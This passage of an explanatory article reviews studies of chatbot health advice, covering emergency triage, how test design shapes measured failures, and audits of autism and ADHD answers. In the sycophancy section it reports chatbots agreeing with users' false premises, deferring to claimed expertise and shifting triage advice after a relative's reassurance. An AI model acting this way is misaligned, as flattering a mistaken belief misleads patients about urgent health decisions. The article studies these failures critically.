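In the clearest example in the transcripts, two participants asked GPT-4o about the same scenario. A 20-year-old student develops a severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal. Both participants told the chatbot about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

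Only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That detail matters because a migraine usually builds up over time, while the pain of a bleed tends to reach full force almost at once. The first participant had the same scenario but left the detail out, presumably without realising that it mattered more than the rest.

The chatbot should have advised urgent care despite the omission, because the first message described a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can also be signs of meningitis. A triage nurse would have asked how quickly the pain began, and the answer would probably have led both participants to hospital.

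One pair of conversations can't prove that the word "suddenly" made the difference. Pu and colleagues found that the level of care ChatGPT recommends can change when someone repeats a question. The first participant might therefore have received better advice by sending the same message again, but nothing in the reply would have prompted them to do so.

### Why ordinary tests missed the problem

The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is drawn from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several scenarios a model scored above 80% on the related exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

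Simulated patients were not a much better check. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the human participants did. Its results on each scenario were also unrelated to how hard people found it to identify the condition. A model playing a patient probably describes symptoms in a more orderly way than a person, and it may be better at picking out the useful part of a reply.

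Current models' HealthBench scores have the same limitation, because they cannot show what a person would do after reading the reply.

The Oxford experiment was also artificial, since participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness they did not have. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will also do better.

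### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) describes it as a tab within ChatGPT where users can upload medical records and connect Apple Health and fitness apps. The article also reports that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, a figure that covers ChatGPT as a whole. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* notes that OpenAI first released the new product to a small group of users, none of them in the EU, Switzerland or the UK.

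Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested it almost immediately, from January 9 to 11. The main test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and lab results. The researchers collected 960 answers by running each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer.

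The prompt asked for one of four letters:

- A: monitor the problem at home.
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to the emergency room now.

The chatbot was also told to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had classified every case beforehand.

Many headlines reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a figure based on 33 of 64 answers about two illnesses. The chatbot under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood, in five of 32. In a separate set of emergencies with unmistakable signs (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it made no such errors in 128 answers. Across all six emergencies, the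 rate was 33 out of 192, or 17%.

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, peak flow, a measure of how fast a person can breathe out, had fallen to 320 litres a minute from a personal best of 520. Blood oxygen was low, and carbon dioxide was raised. Together, these readings suggest that the lungs may soon fail. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health repeatedly noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

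The chatbot also made the opposite error. When patients only needed to rest at home, it recommended more care than necessary in 65% of answers, and in 95% when the message contained no measurements. It sent none of these patients to the emergency room, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). An unneeded appointment is much less dangerous than a missed asthma attack, but a user who is told to see a doctor for every sore throat learns little from the advice.

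Another result is harder to explain. ChatGPT Health can show a crisis message when a user describes suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had identified a method of suicide, the message appeared in all 16 runs that gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the runs that also included vital signs and lab results.

### How much of the 52% comes from the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold." The company also told Medical Economics that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. This objection is fair, because the prompt ruled out such questions.

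In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format mattered. They were working in Australia and could not access ChatGPT Health there, so they tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 cases. They used the original prompt, a version without its answer instructions, and a rewrite in a patient's own style. The results below cover the four vignettes behind the 52% figure, which are the asthma and ketoacidosis cases in both versions.

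| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's style | One letter only | 21% |

All the under-triage in the patient-style, free-text answers was advice graded C. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically advised the user to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the user couldn't take them. The two AI judges were told to score the main recommendation, so they often graded this advice C. When the same message asked for a letter answer, the models chose D every time.

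Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that the 52% figure is not a stable property of today's models. Their experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was graded, because each format produced a new answer. An earlier version of their paper argued that natural conversation improves triage, but they dropped that claim after a fuller test. In that test, patient-style questions with free-text answers scored 3.1 points lower than the original prompt across all 60 cases.

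The asthma case remains a problem. When the message gave only symptoms and history, just seven of 42 answers across the four formats sent the patient to the emergency department. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers thought the label of D was too strict for someone who could still speak in full sentences, and rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. But this was only one physician, who was also one of the paper's authors, while the label in the original test was based on the judgment of three physicians and published asthma guidelines. Some of the apparent error is a disagreement between doctors, and the rest may be a real weakness in judging a worsening illness.

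Of the free-text answers to all 60 cases, 60% made going to the emergency department depend on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading or whether an inhaler had helped. A nurse on the telephone would wait for the reply and then decide, but a chatbot user has to take the reading, understand it and act on it. The Oxford participants often left out of their answers even the names of conditions mentioned in the chat, so users probably will not follow every branch of a conditional plan.

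### When the question contains the mistake

Users can get poor guidance from a chatbot when their question leaves out a detail or includes a false belief. For example, "Which antibiotic works best for a cold?" contains a false premise, since colds are viral and antibiotics do not treat them. The reply should correct that premise, because a comparison of antibiotics would be poor guidance even if every statement in it were accurate.

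Chatbots also tend to agree with what a user says or seems to want, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. Training on rated answers is probably part of the cause, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. In its review of earlier research, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) reports that models trained to be warmer validate incorrect beliefs more often. Larger models appear less sycophantic, but a model that writes out its reasoning may use it to justify the user's mistake.

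Researchers usually measure sycophancy by pairing a medical question with a plausible false claim and counting how often the model agrees with the claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models deferred more when the user claimed expertise, cited sources or appealed to expert consensus. A user who quotes a misleading article to the chatbot may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks the same question without it. A model may also respond differently to a belief stated in the opening message than to an objection raised after it has answered.

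In the ChatGPT Health test, half of the messages included an "anchoring statement", such as a friend's or relative's view that the symptoms were nothing much. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring letters, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 answers (3.3%) without the statement and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it. The statement had no significant effect on under-triage in clear-cut urgent cases.

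This is limited evidence of harm, since about 96% of the answers in the borderline cases stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. Whether the effect counts as sycophancy is also debatable, because a relative who has seen the patient may know something useful. But a patient's description of the symptoms should count for far more than someone else's casual reassurance, and many people have already heard such reassurance when they ask a chatbot about a symptom.

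A false premise may have contributed to the bromide poisoning that DeVerna and colleagues describe. The man had already decided to cut out chloride, and he may have asked ChatGPT only what could replace it, without mentioning food. The conversation is lost, so nobody knows what he asked or whether ChatGPT asked what the substitute was for.

### Whether better interviews close the gap

Developers can reduce the first part of the loss in the Oxford study, missing information, by making the chatbot ask for it. The best evidence comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. They described their own symptoms instead of acting out a scenario. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer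 chatbots. The other four asked for more information before settling on a list of possible diagnoses, using either the standard questions doctors learn in training or questions the model chose.

The researchers checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that some participants reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. The versions that asked standard medical questions included the reported diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already dated when the study ended, so the gain came from changing the conversation, not from a stronger model.

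The researchers also compared the chatbot with doctors on 517 of the conversations. The chatbot's lists of possible diagnoses were more likely to include the reported one, with odds about 2.6 times those of the doctors' lists. The doctors had only the transcripts and couldn't ask questions, so the result is weak evidence of how the chatbot would compare with a consultation. Some participants already had their diagnosis when they started chatting, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms.

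Breda and colleagues attribute the poor Oxford results largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from lay users. The Oxford figures only partly support this, since more than half of the loss came after a relevant condition had appeared in the chat. SymptomAI's accuracy score measures only the list the chatbot produced, not whether participants understood it, picked the right item or went to the right place for care.

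Another Google prototype, Wayfinding AI, put its questions in a column beside the answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), the prototype asked clarifying questions in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary chatbot. Users found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but the comparison measured their satisfaction, not the accuracy of what they learned. Widely used chatbots now often ask for more information too, as Pu and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

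Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with current models, so it is unknown whether the gap persists. It has probably narrowed, because newer models make fewer errors and ask more questions, but there is less reason to expect that people have become better at choosing among the suggestions. A larger trial in China, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, could help answer this. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to its registration details on Veeva, it compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine and measures the diagnoses and care decisions they reach themselves.

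## What chatbots get right and wrong about autism and ADHD

Several teams have audited chatbots' answers to general and treatment questions about autism and ADHD. They found few plainly false answers. The usual fault was missing information, so the size of the problem depends on how much each team expected an answer to contain.

### An audit of 88 questions about ADHD

*Accuracy and reproducibility of ChatGPT responses to parent and patient inquiries* (Bilgiç and Turan, 2026), by two child psychiatrists in Türkiye, is the most detailed audit on ADHD. They collected about 160 questions from Google searches, parents' forums and the websites of professional bodies, then cut these to 88, partly by removing duplicates and questions specific to one child. In mid-December 2025 they typed each question into ChatGPT twice, in separate chats, without saying who was asking. They used GPT-4o, an older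 model than ChatGPT 5, which had been available since August.

The two psychiatrists graded the answers independently against guidelines such as NICE's. A senior colleague settled their disagreements. They rated 59.1% of answers fully correct, 27.3% incomplete and 13.6% mixed or potentially misleading. No answer received the lowest grade, "inaccurate or irrelevant".

| Type of question | Fully correct | Incomplete | Mixed or misleading |
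| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic knowledge (30) | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Diagnosis and assessment (22) | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Treatment and medication (21) | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Long-term outcomes (15) | 8 | 4 | 3 |

These columns add up to 51, 24 and 13 answers, but the paper's overall percentages are based on 52, 24 and 12, so it has counted one answer in two different ways.

The same data could be used to report that ChatGPT was wrong 0% of the time, misleading 13.6% of the time, or less than fully correct 41% of the time. The 0% figure is the easiest to misread because it counts only answers that were entirely wrong. An answer with one false statement among several true ones counted as mixed. The sample is also small. If 3% of answers to such questions were entirely wrong, a set of 88 would still contain none about one time in fifteen.

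The 41% is misleading in the other direction, because it includes answers that were true but less detailed than a specialist would like. When asked whether ADHD medication affects brain development, GPT-4o replied that there was no clear evidence of harm. The psychiatrists marked this down for leaving out recent research, including brain-imaging studies with tentative evidence of a benefit, but a parent would lose little by not knowing about those studies.

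Other omissions matter more. GPT-4o described long-term stimulant use as common and considered safe, but did not stress that doctors must keep checking a child's growth, heart, sleep and mood. Asked whether a child would outgrow ADHD, it replied that symptoms often improve and that some people no longer meet the criteria as adults. Both statements are true, but ADHD frequently persists, and a parent could take the reply as a reason to wait and see.

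Bilgiç and Turan do not say which of these examples they graded incomplete and which misleading, and the two are hard to tell apart. The 13.6% figure is probably the most useful of the three for a parent, but it depends on how two people made that distinction.

The two psychiatrists often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that accounts for chance, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both used the grades in roughly the final proportions, they would have agreed on about 44% of answers by chance. A kappa of 0.52 means their actual agreement was about halfway between that and 100%, or around 73%. Most disagreements were over whether an answer was fully correct or incomplete, so another pair of psychiatrists could easily have changed the 59.1% figure by several points.

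The share of fully correct answers fell from 66.7% on basic knowledge to 47.6% on treatment and medication, but the differences between the four types of question were not statistically significant. With only 21 treatment questions, the true share of fully correct treatment answers could be anywhere from about 28% to 68%. A drop is still plausible, because good advice about medicines depends on side effects, other conditions and follow-up, and general answers tend to leave some of these out.

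The two answers had the same core content for 77 of the 88 questions (87.5%). The psychiatrists ignored differences in wording and detail, and counted a pair as different only for changes such as a different recommendation or a critical warning missing from one answer. Pu and colleagues found much less overlap between repeated ChatGPT answers, but they used a far stricter comparison that counted every clinical point.

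In August 2025, Han, Xing and Zhou ran a narrower test of newer models, reported in *Evaluating large language models for ADHD education* (2026). They put three questions to ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4, ten times each, to see whether the answers would suit sports coaches with no training in ADHD. All three models described the condition in line with DSM-5. Their answers also agreed that ADHD medicines generally do not conflict with exercise, as long as people monitor their heart rate and blood pressure and stay hydrated.

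The answers were accurate but hard to read. Han and colleagues found that understanding them required more than twelve years of schooling, while public health bodies usually recommend text that a child of 11 to 14 could follow. One DeepSeek answer on medication scored –23 on a reading-ease scale that normally runs from 0 to 100. A coach might well stop reading before reaching the advice on heart rate.

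### What the autism audits found

Early studies of chatbots and autism tested models that are no longer available. McFayden, Bristol and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT-4's answers were largely correct and clear, but offered too little practical advice and gave unreliable references. Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism*, summarise another 2024 study, which used 239 questions from online consultations about autism. Raters preferred the doctors' answers 47% of the time, ChatGPT-4's 35% and those of ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, 18%, but they rated ChatGPT-4's answers the most empathetic.

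Rakap, Gulboy and colleagues (2025) extended the first of these studies in *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use*. In May 2025, they tested ChatGPT 4, Gemini 2.0 and Microsoft Copilot with 44 questions that parents and other caregivers commonly ask. They asked the questions in English from the United States, England and Türkiye, and in Turkish from Türkiye, then scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 4.

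In English, the average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.0, with ChatGPT highest and little difference between countries. Answers in Turkish scored lower, and Copilot's fell the most, to 3.3. It is hard to convert these scores into an error rate because "accuracy" is an average of correctness, clarity and conciseness, so clear, concise writing could offset a fair amount of error. For example, an answer that was only "somewhat correct" (2 points) but perfectly clear and concise (4 points each) would also score 3.3.

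The chatbots differed much more in other respects.

| Chatbot, country and language | Answers with a clear action to take | References per answer | Answers in mainly medical wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, US, English | 43% | 0 | 61% |
| Gemini, US, English | 84% | 7.4 | 71% |
| Copilot, US, English | 32% | 0.8 | 68% |
| ChatGPT, Türkiye, Turkish | 34% | 0 | 71% |
| Gemini, Türkiye, Turkish | 80% | 1.3 | 66% |
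| Copilot, Türkiye, Turkish | 34% | 0.9 | 77% |

Gemini was far more likely to suggest an action caregivers could take. The test was lenient, since an answer passed if it clearly named a single action, and nobody checked whether the action was a good one. A low score is also not always a fault, because half the questions were about what autism is, how clinicians diagnose it and what causes it, and some of those need only an explanation.

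ChatGPT, the most accurate of the three, gave no references, so a parent who wanted to check an answer had to find sources themselves. Gemini averaged more than seven references per answer in the US but fewer than two in Turkish. In English, about two thirds or more of Gemini's links led to .org, .gov or .edu addresses, which Rakap and colleagues counted as scholarly, compared with only 31% in Turkish. A .org address is little guarantee that a source is scholarly, because anyone can register one.

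The last column of the table concerns a dispute about how to talk about autism. Medical wording presents it as a disorder with symptoms and deficits, while neurodiversity-affirming wording, which many autistic people prefer, presents it as a difference that brings strengths as well as difficulties. Between 57% and 77% of answers were mainly medical, depending on the chatbot and setting, and nearly all the rest mixed the two styles. At most two of the 44 answers in any setting were mainly affirming.

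An answer in medical wording can still be accurate. The diagnostic criteria use the same wording, and a parent preparing for an assessment will need to understand it. But such an answer may give a parent whose child has just received a diagnosis a long list of things wrong with the child and nothing about what the child might do well, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that omission.

#### Broad and specific questions

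The wording of the question made a large difference in a study from Romania, *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*. Nădășan, Păroiu and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek in English and Romanian in June and July 2025. They first asked one broad question, "What should a parent know about ASD?" (autism spectrum disorder), and marked each chatbot's answer against a checklist of 24 points. Then they asked a separate question about each point.

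In English, average accuracy rose from 6.0 out of 10 with the broad question to 8.3 with the specific ones, and in Romanian from 5.6 to 8.0. The English answers to the broad question covered only about 13 of the 24 points on average, and Copilot's covered eight.

Some of the improvement comes from how the answers were scored. A point earned full marks only if the information was correct and complete, and half marks if it was partly correct and incomplete. A chatbot that covers a dozen topics in one reply can give each only a sentence or two, so it could score around 5 out of 10 without saying anything false. Nădășan and colleagues found no dangerous advice in the answers and attributed the low scores mostly to missing information.

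Specific questions still produce more useful answers, whatever the cause, but a parent new to autism doesn't know which 24 questions to ask. Someone who has never heard that autistic people often have other conditions is unlikely to ask about them.

The study also scored 25 websites in each language. English websites averaged 6.9 for accuracy, not significantly different from the chatbots' scores on either kind of question. In Romanian, the chatbots' answers to specific questions scored significantly higher than the websites (8.0 against 6.1). But the researchers had sampled the websites in 2019, six years before the chatbots, and a web page, like a reply to the broad question, has to cover the whole topic. The results are better evidence for asking precise questions than for choosing chatbots over websites.

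#### Myths about autistic people

Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) are much harsher on chatbots, concluding in *When Machines Get It Wrong* that they spread autism myths more than humans do. They gave 28 statements about autism, 18 of them myths, to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini and to 178 people they recruited in Spain in May 2025. They report error rates of 44.8% for the chatbots and 36.2% for the people.

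The 36.2% error rate given for humans doesn't match the paper's own tables. On average, 22% of participants agreed with each myth and 28% failed to agree with each true statement, which makes an overall error rate of about 24%. The paper gives no chatbot results for individual statements, so readers cannot check the chatbots' 44.8% in the same way. It would be unwise to rely on either number until someone can check the chatbot figure.

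The paper reports that the chatbots did well on myths that scientists have often rebutted, such as the idea that screens cause autism, and worse on claims about autistic people's inner lives, such as that they have no empathy. This pattern is plausible because chatbots learn from text, and older writing about autism contains many claims like the one about empathy. But testing it would require a study that publishes the chatbots' answers.

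#### A chatbot built for the purpose

Some developers are building specialised chatbots for families, such as Hazel, which the company Sylva made for parents of autistic and neurodivergent children. In *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, Jackson Brown, Stewart Muscat and colleagues (2026) rated Hazel's answers to 400 questions from parents' online groups. The average scores for safety, empathy and usefulness were between 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5.

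These are excellent scores, but the paper's authors gave them, with no general-purpose chatbot for comparison. In a second test, one evaluator rated 50 of Hazel's answers alongside clinicians' answers without being told which was which. The team first deleted Hazel's opening and closing sentences, because stock phrases such as "Thank you for sharing" would have revealed which answers were Hazel's. Even then, the evaluator guessed the source correctly 74% of the time. Both tests offer little help to a parent choosing between Hazel and ChatGPT.

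### Who wrote the questions and who marked the answers

Most of these audits are small. The 2024 autism study used 239 questions, but the next largest set put to a general-purpose chatbot had 88, all about ADHD, and was tested on only one model. The Romanian team asked each question once. In most of the studies, the researchers graded the answers themselves, and none recruited parents, autistic people or people with ADHD as graders. Although a psychiatrist can tell whether an answer is correct, a parent can better judge whether it helps with everyday tasks such as getting a child ready for school.

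These studies largely leave out adults. Rakap's team wrote its questions for caregivers of children aged about 2 to 18, the Romanian study's questions were about what a parent should know, and child psychiatrists marked the ADHD answers. Little of this helps a 45-year-old man who wants to know whether he can take stimulants with his blood pressure tablets. *When conviction outpaces evidence* does cover adults with possible ADHD, but it is about self-assessment.

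The questions were also easier than many real ones. Bilgiç and Turan excluded any that mentioned a particular child's age, other conditions or treatment history, because such questions have no standard answer. Parents' most pressing questions tend to include those details. Each question was also asked on its own, so the results cannot show whether a chatbot would have corrected an omission or made a new mistake when the parent asked a follow-up question.

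### Contested causes and treatments

Graders normally check a chatbot's answers against health authorities' advice. But on some questions about the causes and treatment of autism, authorities and researchers have recently disagreed, or the official position has changed. Graders and chatbot users then have to decide which source to trust.

#### Vaccines

The evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is clear. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes a Danish study of more than 650,000 children born between 1999 and 2011, about 6,500 of whom received an autism diagnosis. The risk of autism did not differ significantly between children who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and those who did not. This was also true of children with an autistic sibling, who might have been more vulnerable.

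Chatbots have mostly answered questions about vaccines correctly, and vaccines were also the topic they handled best in the BMJ Open audit. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski gave four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination (*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, 2026). ChatGPT scored lowest, with 86% correct, and Gemini scored highest, with 98%. The multiple-choice format makes the test easier, though, because the correct answer is among the options.

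In *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*, experts worded their questions neutrally and gave ChatGPT only moderate marks for correcting misinformation. The paper suggests that sycophancy could make the answers worse for real users, who often state their beliefs as fact. A worried parent, for example, may write "I know the vaccine caused my son's autism" instead of asking "Do vaccines cause autism?"

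In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one of the most authoritative sources of health information, revised its web page on autism and vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the CDC now states on the page that a link is possible and needs study, although a large body of research has disproved it. A spokesman for the US health department defended the change to CBS News, arguing that studies have not "definitively ruled out potential associations." The president of the Autism Science Foundation, a charity, disputed the change, answering that no study can prove that one thing does not cause another. She is right, and by the department's standard no vaccine or medicine could ever be cleared of causing a condition.

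Chatbots that search the web can now get this question wrong by preferring government health sites to blogs, which is normally a sensible rule. A model that answers from its training alone might do better than one that has read the CDC's page. No published test appears to have compared the two since the change.

On September 29, 2026, the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises to answer only from official government sources. This restriction makes it only as reliable as those sources. Its health answers cite agencies such as the CDC. About a day later, the physician and journalist Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other topics. She reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that some answers were right and others wrong.

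#### Paracetamol in pregnancy

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is harder because the studies conflict. Many have found slightly more autism among children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* cites a review of 46 studies, most of which reported some association with later neurodevelopmental problems. But women take paracetamol for illnesses that cause fever or pain, and the illness might explain the association, as might genetic differences between families. Researchers can partly account for these differences by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another, and such comparisons have cast doubt on the link.

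*A Noisy Signal?* cites a meta-analysis restricted to physician-confirmed autism diagnoses. The odds of autism were 1.10 times as high after exposure to paracetamol (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.24), so the data are compatible with no effect. About 32 in every 1,000 American eight-year-olds have an autism diagnosis. If the increase were real and paracetamol caused it, exposure would raise that to about 35 in 1,000.

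*Acetaminophen and pregnancy*, a 2026 review, is less reassuring. It argues that the possible risks of paracetamol deserve more research, though it calls the drug "the least harmful therapeutic option" and accepts that untreated pain and fever can seriously harm both mother and fetus. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists still recommends paracetamol as the first choice when a pregnant woman needs it, at the lowest effective dose for the shortest time.

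ChatGPT-5 gave much the same advice when obstetricians in Texas tested it. Contemporary OB/GYN's *How does AI handle questions about acetaminophen use in pregnancy?* (2026) reports that its answers matched the guidelines of two American specialist societies, gave a maximum daily dose of 3,000 mg and directed the user to those societies. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a conference poster about a single chatbot. Agreement with the guidelines is also a limited test, because a good answer would explain that some studies have found an association, that it may not be causal, and that a high fever carries risks of its own.

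#### Leucovorin

Leucovorin is a form of folate, a B vitamin, that can reach the brain by a different route from ordinary folic acid. Some autistic people have antibodies that block the usual route, and a few research groups have tried leucovorin as a treatment. *Unmetabolized Folic Acid* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved a leucovorin product on March 10, 2026 for a deficiency in which too little folate gets into the brain. The agency did not approve it for autism.

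Two reviews differ in how they interpret the trials of leucovorin for autism. *Unmetabolized Folic Acid* counts four small randomised trials, with different comparison groups and outcomes, and describes their results as suggestive but not confirmatory. *Folate in autism neurodevelopment*, from August 2026, is more favourable, concluding that leucovorin may improve some symptoms in autistic children when given alongside other treatment. Neither review supports telling a parent that leucovorin is a proven treatment for autism.

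There appears to be no published test of what chatbots say about leucovorin, a topic they are prone to get wrong. A model whose training ended before March 2026 would miss the approval unless it searched the web. One that did search would find many pages with "leucovorin", "autism" and "approved" close together, and could easily lose the distinction between the deficiency and autism when summarizing them. A parent who is told about the approval but not this distinction may go looking for a prescription. DeVerna and colleagues describe chatbots dropping qualifications from other advice.

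When families look beyond prescription medicines, chatbots can also point them to private clinics' claims about stem cells, as Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports.

### Compared with social media

For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a video. Researchers at the University of East Anglia reviewed evidence on more than 5,000 posts about mental health and neurodivergence from YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X. According to Disability Scoop's *Autism Misinformation Widespread On Social Media, Study Finds*, misinformation was most common in posts about neurodivergence, including autism and ADHD. On TikTok, 52% of ADHD videos and 41% of autism videos contained inaccuracies.

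Moderation and expertise both seem to help. On YouTube Kids, which has tighter moderation, the figure for ADHD was 8.9%. Health professionals' posts were also more accurate than others, but there were relatively few of them.

TikTok's 52% and GPT-4o's 13.6% are not directly comparable, because the two teams defined "misleading" differently and judged different material. The psychiatrists graded whole answers to plain questions they had chosen, while the reviewers judged videos designed to attract viewers. Many videos are also personal stories, which can help people feel understood even if they make poor medical guidance. Still, the gap is large enough that a current chatbot would probably answer a general question about ADHD more accurately than a randomly chosen TikTok video.

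A chatbot replies to a question, whereas a social media feed keeps showing people posts like those they have already watched. Disability Scoop reports the researchers' concern that this leads some people to worry needlessly that they have a condition, and others to delay care. Watching many similar misleading videos can make a claim feel like common knowledge, even though a single video may have little effect.

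The National Autistic Society's *Rising misinformation leaves autistic people afraid to speak openly* presents the results of a British survey of autistic people, parents and carers in October 2026. Garcia (2026) reports in *Politicians’ lies are hurting autistic people* that 84% of respondents had come across misinformation about autism in the mainstream media in the past year, 77% on social media and 72% from politicians or other public figures. Chatbots were not in the top three, perhaps because they give fewer false answers, or because people can report only the misinformation they recognise and a mistake in a calm, well-organised reply is easy to miss.

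Many people get information from both videos and chatbots. Someone who has watched videos about ADHD may ask a chatbot about a claim from one of them, and will probably phrase the question as though the claim were true. The ADHD and autism audits used neutrally worded questions, so they did not test how well chatbots handle questions phrased this way.

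## Personal questions about autism and ADHD

An adult who keeps missing deadlines may ask a chatbot whether this is ADHD. That question has an answer, but a chat can collect only part of the evidence for it. An autistic woman may ask whether to join her colleagues for drinks, a question that may have no single right answer.

### What an assessment collects

An assessment draws on more sources of information than a chat, which usually has one. *Thorough clinical child psychiatric diagnostic evaluation and validation* describes an unusually full assessment, used in research on nine-year-olds. Clinicians interviewed both child and parent about present and past symptoms of many disorders, and asked for more detail whenever the answer to a screening question was positive. They asked the parent 20 more questions about autism because the general interview was poor at identifying it. They also rated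 the child's behaviour with a structured observation tool and gave an intelligence test.

Different sources of information about a person help to correct one another. *Evaluating attention deficit and hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* points out that young children struggle to put feelings into words, adolescents may deny having problems, and parents are not always impartial. Clinicians therefore add rating scales from people such as teachers. For adults, the criteria for ADHD include signs before age 12, but a 45-year-old may remember little of that time, or mostly the parts that fit. A parent or an old school report can fill some of the gaps.

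A chatbot has only the user's own account, so it can't detect that someone who reports no trouble with conversation keeps interrupting questions.

### Tests on written cases and interviews

Researchers have mostly tested language models on material that someone else had already gathered. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 29 studies of screening or diagnosis. Fourteen used existing material, 13 used written cases or other simulations, and only two collected new data from people.

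In *An in-silico comparative cross-sectional diagnostic-accuracy study evaluating artificial intelligence platforms*, Serbaya, Surbaya and colleagues (2026) tested six AI tools in January 2026 on 20 published case reports about children. Ten of the children were autistic, and the other ten had conditions that can look similar, such as ADHD, anxiety and speech delay. The researchers gave each tool every case three times and used the majority answer.

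Gemini 3 Pro classified all 20 children correctly, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each got 16 right. The tools other than Gemini identified between 60% and 90% of the autistic children, a measure called sensitivity. GPT-5.2 and Claude must therefore each have missed one to four autistic children and wrongly labelled at most three non-autistic children as autistic.

With only ten non-autistic children, even a perfect score is weak evidence about false positives. A tool that wrongly labelled one in four such children would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The cases were also easier than a parent's question, because a clinician had already picked out the relevant behaviour and several of the autistic children had little or no speech. The researchers removed the diagnoses but kept the published wording, so the models' training data may have included the same reports with the diagnoses.

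A harder test has the model gather the information itself. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model, interviewed 303 people recruited online. Of these, 248 had reported a clinician's diagnosis of a mental health condition, autism or ADHD, and 55 were healthy controls. The chatbot began with open questions, settled on a likely condition and then went through the DSM-5 criteria one by one. It then estimated the probability of each of nine conditions, and 50% or more counted as a yes.

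The model correctly identified 82% of people with ADHD (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 80% of people without it (specificity). For autism, both figures were 90%. A standard six-question ADHD questionnaire did about as well as the interview (81% and 80%). The autism questionnaire scored 54% and 49%, little better than chance, so the model's advantage for autism reflects the questionnaire's poor performance as much as the model's accuracy.

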